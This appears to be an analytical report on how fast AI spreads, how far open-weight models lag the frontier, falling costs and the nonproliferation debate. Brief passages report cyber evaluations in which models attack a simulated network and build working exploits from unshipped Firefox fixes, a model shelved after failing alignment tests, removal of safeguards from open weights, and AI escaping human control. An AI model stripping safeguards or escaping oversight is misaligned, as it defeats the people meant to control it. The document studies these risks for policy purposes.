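Narayanan and Kapoor split AI's progress into steps that move at different speeds. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns them into products. Adoption and diffusion follow. A laboratory breakthrough speeds up invention but does not remove the limits on the other steps.

In a July 2026 lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan divided the process slightly differently, into capabilities, products, early adoption and adaptation. In programming, models learned to write code, companies built coding agents around them, and programmers worked out how to supervise the agents. Adaptation would change the industry itself. For example, companies might stop buying software designed for millions of customers and have their own written to order. Narayanan thinks adaptation takes decades and has not really started,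 even in programming.

Another premise is that AI spreads slowly where mistakes do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier helped collect about 50 uses of statistical prediction to make decisions about individuals, such as who might commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most relied on simple techniques that were decades old, and none used transformers, the design behind today's language models. One reason is that complex models can fail in ways that testing misses. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in Epic's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, but a prediction is useful only before then.

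Building a reliable product can also require experience that a laboratory can't supply. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Driverless cars improved through a similar cycle of driving, collecting data and driving better, but this took more than two decades because each round had to be safe enough for real roads. Much of what an organisation knows is not written down, and privacy rules limit what it can share, so each sector may have to go through this slow learning separately. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, which identifies the assumptions behind forecasts of slow progress, asks whether anyone can develop human-level AI inside a laboratory.

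Organisations and laws also have to change. Factories took about 40 years to make the changes needed to get most of the benefit of electric motors, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to need changes on a similar scale.

These premises support slow change in hospitals, courts and transport better than slow change everywhere, because the evidence on safety concerns decisions that can ruin someone's life, and most office work doesn't involve such decisions. The figure of "decades" also comes from the record of earlier technologies. Organisations certainly have to adapt, but that need alone doesn't show whether adapting takes five years or forty.

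### What Narayanan and Kapoor have conceded

In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor clarified that they expect AI's effects to be gradual even if capabilities improve quickly. They also distinguished deployment, which gives people access to a model, from diffusion, which requires people to use it. Nearly a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users used one on any given day.

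OpenAI's release of GPT-5 in August 2025 supports the case for faster spread. The model chose automatically when to think, and use of thinking models rose sharply without users needing training or a reorganised workplace. The obstacle had largely been the menu for choosing a model, which OpenAI removed for everyone at once.

Narayanan and Kapoor concede in the guide that instant deployment probably made diffusion slightly faster. They also admit that their thesis might be wrong, and say this is more likely if AI becomes able to improve itself. If it is wrong, they expect it to be entirely wrong rather than slightly off.

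Narayanan and Kapoor conceded more in 2026. In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, they called adoption in programming "exceptionally rapid". In May, writing with colleagues, they acknowledged mounting evidence that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods with little or no human help. They also noted that slow diffusion does not protect against attackers, who can do harm without waiting for an organisation to change. They were partly answering the journalist Derek Thompson, whose *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) discussed their essay and agreed with them about jobs but not about risk.

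Their thesis is harder to test because it is partly a recommendation. They want laws and norms that keep people responsible for what AI does. If such rules slow AI's spread, their forecast comes true, but if governments abandon the rules and AI spreads quickly, they could reasonably say that society didn't follow their advice.

### Why AI might spread faster

Critics say AI lacks many of the obstacles that slowed electricity. In *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), the blogger oliviahelens compares AI with smartphones, web search and social media, which spread widely within years. More than half of American adults owned a smartphone by 2013, six years after the first iPhone, and a chatbot doesn't require a new device.

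Narayanan and Kapoor object that the number of users is a poor measure of how much people use AI. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but that use accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. oliviahelens replies that the survey excluded AI built into companies' own systems and probably missed the heaviest users. Those omissions could matter a lot, since a small share of OpenAI's users with organisational accounts generates most of the output.

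Another advantage of AI is that people can use it in ordinary language. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves describe computing as a "ladder of generality", on which each step reduces the effort needed to make a computer do something new. Programmers once wrote rules for every task, and machine learning replaced many of those rules with examples. With a language model, a person can describe the task. People still have to know what to ask and judge the answer, but they can start without the training that early computer users needed.

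Unlike electric motors, which could not redesign factories, AI can also do some of the work of fitting itself into a business. For example, a coding agent can write the program that connects a model to a firm's records. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that general AI methods had never come close to replacing the engineering behind AI products. oliviahelens thinks this is already false, because Anthropic's Claude Code had written about 90 percent of its own code.

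But the share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how much work it saves. Narayanan and Kapoor divide software work into deciding what to build, building it, and delivering it, which includes testing, integration and taking responsibility for the result. They cite a study of 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, in which AI agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30 percent more releases.

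Narayanan estimates that execution was perhaps a third of the work. If AI made that third instantaneous and nothing else changed, a team would finish 1 / (1 - 1/3) = 1.5 times as much. In earlier studies, coding took 9 to 61 percent of developers' time, which would limit output to between 1.1 and 2.6 times its previous level. For larger gains, AI would also have to shorten the deciding and delivering.

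The 30 percent increase in releases may understate the benefit. With eight times the code and 1.3 times the releases, each release contains about six times as much code, and some of the extra code must be useful. Narayanan and Kapoor think deciding and delivering will remain hard to automate even with better models, because someone has to understand the software and be accountable for it. Their argument is convincing for a bank's payment system but much less so for a tool that three colleagues use.

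### AI as a worker

The most important difference between AI and electricity may be that AI can act as a worker. Offices, forms and software already suit people, so a system that could read the same instructions, use the same programs and ask colleagues the same questions could take over a job much as a new employee does, without the firm redesigning anything. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made this argument and predicted "drop-in remote workers" that would be much easier to integrate than earlier models, so their economic value might arrive in a jump. oliviahelens makes the related argument that earlier technologies complemented human thought while AI emulates it.

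Narayanan answers that factory owners were disappointed when they first tried the electric motor as a drop-in replacement for the steam engine. But swapping the engine saved little because energy was a small part of most factories' costs, whereas wages are the largest cost of many service businesses. So although reorganisation may still bring the biggest gains, an AI that could do a job might save enough money from the start for firms to adopt it quickly.

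Slow progress in reliability is a better objection. Narayanan's team measured agents from three leading developers over about two years and found that success rates rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only five to ten percentage points. The reliability measures cover whether an agent performs consistently, handles small changes, detects when it has failed, and fails in ways that people can repair.

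Two agents that each complete 70 percent of their tasks would get the same score on an ordinary benchmark, but their consistency affects how a firm can use them. If one always succeeds on the same kinds of task, the firm can hand those over and keep the rest. If the other has a 30 percent chance of failing at any task, the firm has to check everything it does.

AI is still far from replacing remote workers, but it is improving quickly. Torchbearer Community's *Evaluating AI capabilities* reports that the best AI completed 15.83 percent of the real freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, up from under 5 percent for the best systems of 2025. *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues) describes an agent that built an iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store in 2026. It made two errors, one of which needed a person to step in.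 On this one project, the agent worked like a capable junior employee but could not fully replace one.

### Replacing firms that don't adapt

AI can spread even if slow firms don't adapt, as long as faster ones take their customers. The economist Joseph Schumpeter called this process creative destruction. A company founded today can design its work around AI from the start, while an established one has to change its departments, contracts and habits.

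Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and C. J. Krizan found that nearly all the growth in American retailers' labour productivity in the 1990s came from more productive new shops displacing less productive ones. Many of the new shops belonged to established national chains, so if AI spreads in the same way, the firms that benefit need not be start-ups.

There is little direct evidence for AI so far. Narayanan and Kapoor describe "AI rollups", in which investors buy ordinary businesses, such as accounting firms and dental practices, and rebuild them around AI. They say it is too early to tell whether this is more than hype.

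AI can also spread when customers leave a firm for a chatbot, whether or not the firm adopts AI itself. Chegg, which sold homework help, and Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, both laid off staff after AI reduced demand for their services.

Replacement of slow firms saves more time when their customers leave quickly. Slow firms that lose 5 percent of their remaining sales each year still have 60 percent after ten years, while those that lose 20 percent a year have 11 percent. Software customers might leave that quickly. Hospitals and banks are likely to lose customers more slowly, because a new competitor needs licences, premises and trust, and a public school may have no competitor at all. Replacement is therefore likely to speed AI up most in the industries where it already spreads quickly.

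### Which forecasts have held up

So far, people who expect rapid change have forecast AI's capabilities more accurately than people who expect slow change, but its effects on work less accurately. In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the very-rapid-progress scenario *AI 2027*, published forecasts for the years up to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call his technical predictions "eerily accurate" but add that he has accepted that his predictions about society were mostly wrong in direction.

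Programming is the clearest evidence that AI can spread quickly. In April 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI's effect on real software engineering appeared modest, and that unreliability was a major barrier to useful agents. In February 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted by Willison, wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". Newport surveyed more than 300 developers that winter and reported in *On AI Coding and Its Discontents* that most had moved from writing code to instructing agents. The respondents may have been keener on AI than the average developer, but the 2025 essay gave little reason to expect a profession to change its daily routine so quickly.

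Employment has changed more slowly, as Narayanan and Kapoor expected. In spring 2026 American unemployment was below 5 percent and economic growth was about average. The form that New York employers file for mass layoffs asks whether AI was a cause. By late May only Nespresso had said yes, for 46 of about 25,000 laid-off workers. This is a weak test, though, because Narayanan and Kapoor think firms use AI to hire fewer people rather than to dismiss staff, and the form doesn't record reduced hiring.

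Federal Reserve economists found that employment of software engineers was still growing, but about three percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. If this continued for five years, the profession would be about 14 percent smaller than otherwise, a substantial effect for a young technology. In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years. Nothing like that has happened yet, but the forecast runs until 2030.

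In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They reasoned that chance limits how well anyone can do these things, and that skilled people are already close to the limit.

The forecasting prediction looks doubtful. According to oliviahelens, the Forecasting Research Institute found that language models had passed the median member of the public and were about 20 percent behind the best human forecasters. The institute projected that the models would catch up by mid-2027. To refute the prediction, they would have to clearly beat those forecasters, not just match them.

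The persuasion prediction is harder to judge. oliviahelens cites a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4, when given personal details about its opponents, was usually more persuasive than people in one-on-one debates. Participants gave up nothing by changing their minds, so the experiment didn't test whether AI could get people to act against their interests. Both predictions are about what AI can do, so the argument about slow organisations would still hold even if both were wrong.

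Narayanan and Kapoor think their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI becomes able to improve itself, so it matters here whether AI can do AI research. Their August 2026 essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, listed in *At a glance*, presents early evidence from two case studies. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes how the CRUX evaluation project had agents write research papers, which were then rejected. The researchers recorded their predictions before the runs, which makes the result more informative.

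### Speed and ceiling

How fast AI spreads and how far it spreads are separate questions. Suppose two tools each start with 1 percent of a population and follow logistic curves. One has a growth rate of 1.2 per year and a ceiling of 25 percent, and the other has a growth rate of 0.2 and a ceiling of 90 percent. After five years the fast tool has reached 24 percent and the slow one 3 percent. The slow tool catches up after about 18 years and reaches 74 percent after 30. Fast early growth doesn't guarantee wide adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor write that Threads, Meta's social app, initially grew at least as fast as ChatGPT but still ended up as "something of a dud".

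Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly but eventually to have large effects. They wrote that it will not become "a niche like crypto that most people can ignore". oliviahelens thinks they are probably closer to right than wrong on whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035, but objects that the slow pace of institutions is little guide to where AI will be in 50 years. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly argues that if AI gradually becomes able to replace people in most of what they do, "normal" is the wrong word for it, however long it takes.

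Much of the disagreement is therefore about how deeply people will eventually rely on AI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect knowledge workers to become something like crane operators, who control a machine that does the heavy lifting. As AI takes over some decisions, people would move on to harder ones. oliviahelens replies that in chess, people working with computers could for some years beat the strongest computer alone, but from about 2013 the human partner added nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor treat chess as a special case in which a computer's speed is decisive. oliviahelens points out that speed was not the obstacle in predicting protein shapes, where AI raised accuracy from about 40 to 90 percent.

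The chess example shows that adding human judgement to an AI's can stop improving the result. Nobody has to answer for a bad chess move, but a patient or a defendant may want a person to be responsible even if an AI makes better decisions on average. The limit on delegation to AI therefore depends partly on what voters and courts permit, which is not predictable from adoption curves or capability tests.

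### Observations that would separate the two views

Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, *AI as Normal Technology*, list a measure for each stage of the process. Capabilities are measured with benchmarks, products with experiments on how much they help users, early adoption with surveys, and adaptation with economic indicators.

Low use of AI in 2026 doesn't distinguish the two views well, because agents still can't do most jobs. Adoption will be a better test once they can. If an AI could reliably finish 80 percent of the projects in the Remote Labor Index and most clients were still hiring people three years later, slow adaptation would be the likely reason. If most clients switched within a year, that would support the view that AI can be adopted like a new worker.

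| What to watch | Position in 2026 | If adaptation takes decades | If AI spreads like a new worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software releases per developer | Up 30% with agents | Stay below about 1.5 times the old level | Rise several-fold |
| Remote projects | Best AI completes 16% | Clients keep hiring people long after AI can do the work | Clients switch within a year or two |
| Firms built around AI | Too early to measure | Established firms keep most customers | New firms take a large share within five years |
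| High-stakes decisions that nobody reviews | Narayanan and Kapoor expect few | Remain rare | Become common once AI outperforms people on average |

The earliest evidence will probably come from programming, where AI faces fewer obstacles than in most other work. If the software industry still hasn't reorganised by the mid-2030s, most other industries are likely to take even longer. Reorganisation by 2030 would disprove the claim that adaptation always takes decades, but it would be much weaker evidence of how quickly hospitals will adapt.

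The reason adoption levels off helps show whether it has reached its ceiling. If many non-users still face high setup costs or lack training, adoption could rise again when those obstacles shrink. If it levels off among people who can afford AI, know how to use it and have tried several generations of models, it has probably reached its ceiling.

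## How long do frontier capabilities stay with a few developers?

Frontier capabilities now stay with a few developers for roughly three to seven months after their public release, judging by how long open-weight models take to reach the same test scores. Any time a developer spends using a model privately before release adds to this. By the time others catch up, the leading developers usually have newer abilities, so a few companies can stay ahead even though none keeps a particular ability to itself for long.

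Access widens in stages. Once a developer releases a closed model, anyone in a country it serves can pay to use it, but the developer keeps the weights, can watch for misuse and can cut users off. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and remove its safeguards. The largest open models need expensive data-centre chips, but according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best ones that fit on a home computer's graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less.

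### How far behind open-weight models are

The newest measurement is from December 3, 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model scored as high as the best open-weight model on an index that combines many tests. The open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

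Kimi's lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4. It then grew by a day every day because nobody released a better open model. The average lag is therefore longer than the lag on release day. If every leading open model arrived 64 days late and a new one came out every 90 days, the average would be 109 days.

Epoch AI made a similar calculation for every day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, and found that open models lagged by an average of four months. Its earlier study found a lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025. Because scores are uncertain, Epoch AI resampled its data many times and counted an open model as having caught up if it won in at least 5 percent of the samples. Requiring a strictly higher score raises the lag to six months.

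Other measurements from 2026 cover narrower skills. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open AI, compares the length of the tasks that models can complete. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a test of reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* cover cyber skills, such as finding flaws in software and breaking into networks.

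| What the testers compared | Date | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Index of many tests (Raschka) | December 2026 | 3 |
| Index of many tests, daily average (Epoch AI) | January–May 2026 | 4 (6 on the stricter test) |
| Length of tasks (Mozilla) | September 2026 | 4.4 |
| Furniture assembly (Epoch AI) | September 2026 | 7 |
| Cyber tasks and simulated attacks (AISI) | July 2026 | 4–7 |
| Cyber index (Barry) | October 2026 | 6–7 |

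AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 did about as well as a closed model released four months before it. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months before it. AISI gives the simulation result less weight because it has fewer simulations than short tasks.

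Most of these estimates probably understate the lag. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Epoch AI suggests that developers of open models may tune them more aggressively to the public tests.

The evidence for a lag of several months is much better than the evidence for any trend in it. AISI's cyber lag had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it measured through most of 2025, while Epoch AI's general lag had widened slightly. The measures also differ on when the gap was smallest. *How far behind are open models?* found the smallest gap around January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1. Raschka's index puts R1 130 days behind at launch, compared with 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 the summer before.

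### Falling prices

Once a capability exists, the cost of using it falls quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science exam cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

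The cost of reaching a score falls fastest when the score is new, by 75-fold a year, and two years later it falls by 4.7-fold a year. The table shows how the cost of a task that starts at $1,000 would fall. The last column assumes that the decline slows evenly over those two years and then stays at 4.7-fold a year.

| Years after the capability appears | Cost at a constant 13-fold decline | Cost if the decline slows |
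|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 1 | $77 | $27 |
| 2 | $5.90 | $2.90 |
| 3 | $0.46 | $0.61 |

Both columns end below a dollar, but if the decline slows over time, more of it comes in the first year, when people have had the least time to prepare for wide use.

The rate is uncertain. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated that the price of a given level of performance falls 5- to 10-fold a year. If the price falls fivefold a year, the $1,000 task would still cost $8 after three years. These are also prices for answering test questions, and firms have other costs when they use AI.

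Closed models are getting cheaper as well as better. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) concludes that open models threaten the leading companies less than they seem to. That conclusion is about competition, whereas the risk of misuse depends on whether a cheap model has safeguards that somebody can enforce. In AISI's simulated attacks, a full run cost about $85 with either of two Claude models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model got less far.

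### Why the newest abilities stay concentrated

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown explained how leading developers can stay ahead even as the cost of training falls. Chips get cheaper and training methods improve, so a dollar buys more effective training each year. This lets more developers reach any given level of ability, which they called the access effect. The richest developers benefit from the same improvements and can use them to build better models than before, which they called the performance effect. As a result, older abilities spread while the newest stay with the developers that spend the most.

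In a simple calculation, faster progress shortens a follower's lag even if the follower remains just as outspent. If a leader spends ten times as much on training as a follower, both quadruple their spending every year, and each dollar trains three times as effectively as it did a year earlier, then effective training grows 12-fold a year for both. The follower reaches the leader's present level after log 10 / log 12 = 0.93 years, or about 11 months, but the leader is still 11 months ahead by then. If spending stayed flat and only efficiency improved, the lag would be about 2.1 years.

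Much of the 2026 evidence fits the theory. Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. *The Price of Progress* found that the cost of running the newest models on tests was rising 3- to 18-fold a year, while the cost of reaching any given score was falling. On September 1, the top four models on one widely used index were closed and the next four were open, according to Mozilla.

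But followers have caught up faster than one would expect from spending alone. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about an eleventh of the computation that OpenAI used for GPT-5. Under the assumptions above, Moonshot should have been about a year behind. Yet less than six months after GPT-5's release, Kimi K2.5 came within two points of it on Epoch AI's index, a difference well inside the margin of error. Followers can read published research, avoid the leaders' failed experiments and train on leading models' answers, a method called distillation.

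Heavy spending doesn't guarantee a lead either. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released a month before GPT-5, took more than seven times as much computation as training GPT-5, but Grok 4 scored slightly lower than GPT-5. Epoch AI labels its estimates for both models speculative.

Open models are improving faster than closed ones, according to Mozilla's data, but are unlikely to overtake them because a developer can't use distillation to get past the model it is copying. The length of task that open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. Closed models can currently handle tasks about 1.74 times as long, so at those rates open models would draw level in about 11 months. The closed models' lead will matter less for work that last year's models already do well enough.

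### What holds capabilities back

Measured lags start when a closed model becomes public, but its developer has usually been using it for some time. OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 and released it in April 2025, nearly four months later. If an open model matched it four months after that, the public would have waited about eight months from the announcement for an open equivalent. Keeping a model internal delays outside use and outside safety testing, but it delays the model's effects much less, as the mathematical proofs that laboratories published in 2026 showed.

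Cancelling a release may delay a capability only briefly. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters, OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended. In November OpenAI released a more capable successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, about a month after GPT-6.1 Astra had been due.

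Developers can also give a model only to users they have vetted. Anthropic at first offered Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding security flaws, to selected organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could repair important software. AISI counts both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI sold through its API the same month, among the largest jumps in cyber ability it has observed. One developer's restrictions therefore delay access only until a rival sells a similar model.

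In June, Uren (2026) argued prematurely in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that restricting such models no longer made sense because open models had closed the gap. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open model at its release, but still "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models". Barry's October figure of six to seven months also suggests that restrictions on closed models still delay the spread of capabilities somewhat.

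Governments have mostly not restricted the release of open-weight models. The White House has a voluntary scheme for reviewing the cyber risks of some closed models, but it reportedly doesn't cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Mozilla says Washington debated banning open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

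A shortage of computing power delays heavy use more than first use. Epoch AI says demand for AI chips still exceeds supply. A developer short of chips can let everyone try a new model, but it has to charge more or limit how much each customer uses it, which mainly holds back people who want to run agents for hours. Some new abilities also require a lot of computing for each answer. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* argues that this obstacle may be temporary, because the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls so fast.

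The shortage also slows rival developers. Epoch AI estimates that a large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. American export controls on chips contribute to China's shortage. Chinese developers still make the best open models, so the controls seem to have delayed them by months at most on the abilities these tests measure. Without the controls, Chinese developers might have been level or ahead.

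Regional limits delay access to particular products. People in mainland China, for example, have to rely on Chinese models that are a few months behind. Companies have also released some products later in Europe. OpenAI's video generator Sora reached the European Union and Britain nearly three months after the United States.

### Using the interval

The time between a capability's first demonstration and its wide availability gives society a chance to prepare. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner calls this interval an adaptation buffer. She thinks the fear that AI will help terrorists or criminals carry out catastrophic attacks is justified, but disagrees that the only solution is to keep dangerous models from spreading.

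Toner distinguishes controlling the frontier from controlling a fixed capability. Only a few organisations can afford to train the best model at any given time, so governments can realistically keep track of them. But the ability to help a novice attack a power grid stays just as dangerous as it becomes cheaper. Toner compares this to a world in which building a nuclear bomb took less uranium each year, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large plot of land. Controls would have to become steadily more intrusive, and they would still become less effective.

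Toner suggests using the time before these capabilities spread to strengthen defences. Governments could help power grid and water system operators improve their security, encourage companies to build defensive software with the best models, and plan for recovery from a major cyberattack. Against biological attacks, they could screen orders for synthetic DNA, develop vaccines that work against many pathogens, stockpile protective equipment and expand disease monitoring. Toner says she is not an expert in either field and offers these measures as illustrations.

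Developers can also lengthen the interval by delaying publication of their most capable models' weights, which Toner supports as a limited form of nonproliferation. Better forecasts would let preparation begin earlier. In 2025, Toner thought the interval had already begun for models that help novices create known pathogens, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to giving meaningful help.

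Toner thinks that having newer models than attackers protects defenders in some cases, though some people argue it always will. A better model doesn't make a hospital more secure until someone uses it to find the hospital's weaknesses and then repairs them. She also accepts that the interval before capabilities spread could be too short, especially if several dangers arrived at once or a new technique suddenly made widely available models better at hacking. She doesn't think this interval would help much against AI systems that escape human control.

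### The case for restricting spread

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that all countries have an interest in limiting what terrorists can do with AI. They propose treating the most dangerous capabilities somewhat like weapons of mass destruction. Governments would track advanced chips and stop smuggling, protect model weights from theft, and encourage companies to build in safeguards that detect and block malicious use.

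The case for restrictions is strongest where an attack could kill many people and defence takes years. Suppose an open model will match a dangerous capability in six months, and restrictions would delay that by another six. A hospital that needs nine months to replace insecure software would finish in time only with the restrictions. A vaccine programme that needs five years wouldn't finish either way, so a government relying on it would have reason to want much longer restrictions. The disagreement is therefore partly about how long restrictions could last and how quickly defences can improve, and the answers probably differ between cyberattacks and pandemics.

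Narayanan and Kapoor oppose long-term restrictions in their reply to Thompson for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They say nuclear controls work because bombs need enriched uranium, but the main techniques for building AI are well known and rivals can match the frontier within months. Enforcing nonproliferation would eventually require limits on open models and on paid access to closed ones, and a single discovery that made training cheaper could defeat it. They would rather fund defences that work wherever an attack comes from.

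By one estimate, nonproliferation can delay the spread of frontier capabilities by a few months at most. Open models already trail the frontier by roughly that much under today's rules, which let developers publish weights freely. Restrictions enforced by all the leading AI countries might widen the gap, but the United States probably couldn't widen it alone. In December 2026 the best open model was Chinese and the best American one was about three months further behind, so an American ban on open weights would not have changed the measured lag.

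The two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that restricting access may help in the short run, and that testing models before release could give defenders more time. Toner has found that many advocates of nonproliferation, when pressed, want a delay of only a year or two. Hendrycks and colleagues, however, seem to want lasting controls. If controls last only a year or two, their value depends almost entirely on what defenders do in that time.

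### Have defenders used past intervals?

Governments have used the time poorly so far. Narayanan and Kapoor call the US government's record on resilience "underwhelming" and say it has taken no concrete action even on measures that both camps support, such as transparency and auditing. President Biden's 2023 order included the DNA screening that Toner mentions. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025 and in May told officials to revise or replace the screening rules.

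International warnings on cyberattacks were also late. According to Uren, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, issued a call to action in June 2026, two months after Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If open models take six months to gain the abilities of those two models, organisations had about four months left to act on the warning.

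Companies are also using AI for cyber defence beyond Project Glasswing. The network equipment maker Cisco has released open-weight models that search code for vulnerabilities, according to The Next Web. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. The article also quotes Papadatos, a critic of open releases, who says that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot.

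Even a repaired flaw can be dangerous if the repair reaches users slowly. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had built working attacks on six Firefox releases from security fixes that the browser's developers had published but not yet shipped to users. Each attack cost about $1,000. At a 13-fold annual decline, the same attack would cost about $77 one year later. Many defenders hadn't taken long-established precautions either. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said in November that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it had seen.

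The longer history is more encouraging, though defenders often adapted only after serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor describe how early internet worms caused billions of dollars in damage and teenagers brought down major websites. Software makers then improved their browsers and operating systems, paid outsiders to report flaws and automated their testing. Fuzzers, which feed software huge numbers of unusual inputs until something breaks, had long found flaws at a scale no person could match. They were freely available to attackers too, but became standard tools for defence.

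The year 2000 problem is probably the clearest case of defenders preparing in time. Programs that stored years as two digits might have failed at the turn of the century, so companies and governments spent several years and an enormous amount of money on repairs. Few serious failures followed, though some of the spending may have been unnecessary, since countries that did less also had few failures. But everyone knew the deadline and which programs to check, and forecasts of AI capabilities seldom give defenders either.

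## How does the pattern of spread change society's exposure to risk?

If an AI capability stays in a niche, fewer people will suffer from its everyday mistakes. But this gives much weaker protection against criminals, failures of systems that many organisations share, and accidents inside the companies that build AI. Organisations that adopt AI late can even be in more danger than early adopters, because attackers can use AI against them before they adopt it themselves.

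### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Disaster researchers divide risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability. The hazard is an event that could do harm, such as a flood. Exposure is the people, systems and assets it can reach, and vulnerability is how badly it would harm them. Suppose a river floods once in 100 years on average, reaches 1,000 houses and destroys a fifth of the value of each. The average loss is 0.01 × 1,000 × 0.2, or the value of two houses a year. If the owners raise their houses so that a flood destroys only 2 percent of their value, the average loss falls to a fifth of a house a year, although the hazard and exposure are unchanged.

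Exposure to risk is different from task exposure. AI can do little of a farm worker's job, but a thief can still use AI to break into the worker's bank and steal the worker's records.

The spread of AI can change all three parts of a risk. Wider access raises the hazard by adding people who might attack. Wider use raises exposure by bringing more people within reach of a model's mistakes. Deeper use can make people more vulnerable, because those who have stopped doing a task themselves cope worse when the AI fails. The table sorts the main risks by what makes them grow.

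| Risk | What it grows with | Does niche use reduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Bad advice, emotional reliance, loss of skill | Number of users and how much they depend on AI | Yes, roughly in proportion |
| Deliberate misuse | Access, especially for hostile people | Only if the niche is very small or well vetted |
| Many critical systems failing at once | Reliance of those systems on the same few models | Not if the critical systems are in the niche |
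| Accidents before release | Capability, and use inside the laboratory | No |
| Attacks on weakly defended organisations | The gap between attackers and defenders | No, and it can make things worse |

### Harms from everyday use

If a chatbot gives harmful advice in one out of every 100,000 conversations, ten times as many conversations will lead to ten times as many cases of harmful advice. Better models lower the rate, but growing use can outweigh the improvement. If the error rate halves while use triples, the number of errors still rises by half.

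AI assistants can have high error rates on some kinds of question. In 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters checked about 3,000 answers that AI assistants gave to questions about the news, in a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, and found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of them. The models of late 2026 probably do better, and most wrong answers about the news hurt nobody, so the study is better evidence of how often assistants make mistakes than of how much harm those mistakes do.

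Even a low rate of emotional reliance on AI can involve many people. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. At the same rate, 1.2 billion users would include 1.8 million such people. The estimate doesn't measure how many of them ChatGPT harmed, since some may already have been lonely and some may have benefited.

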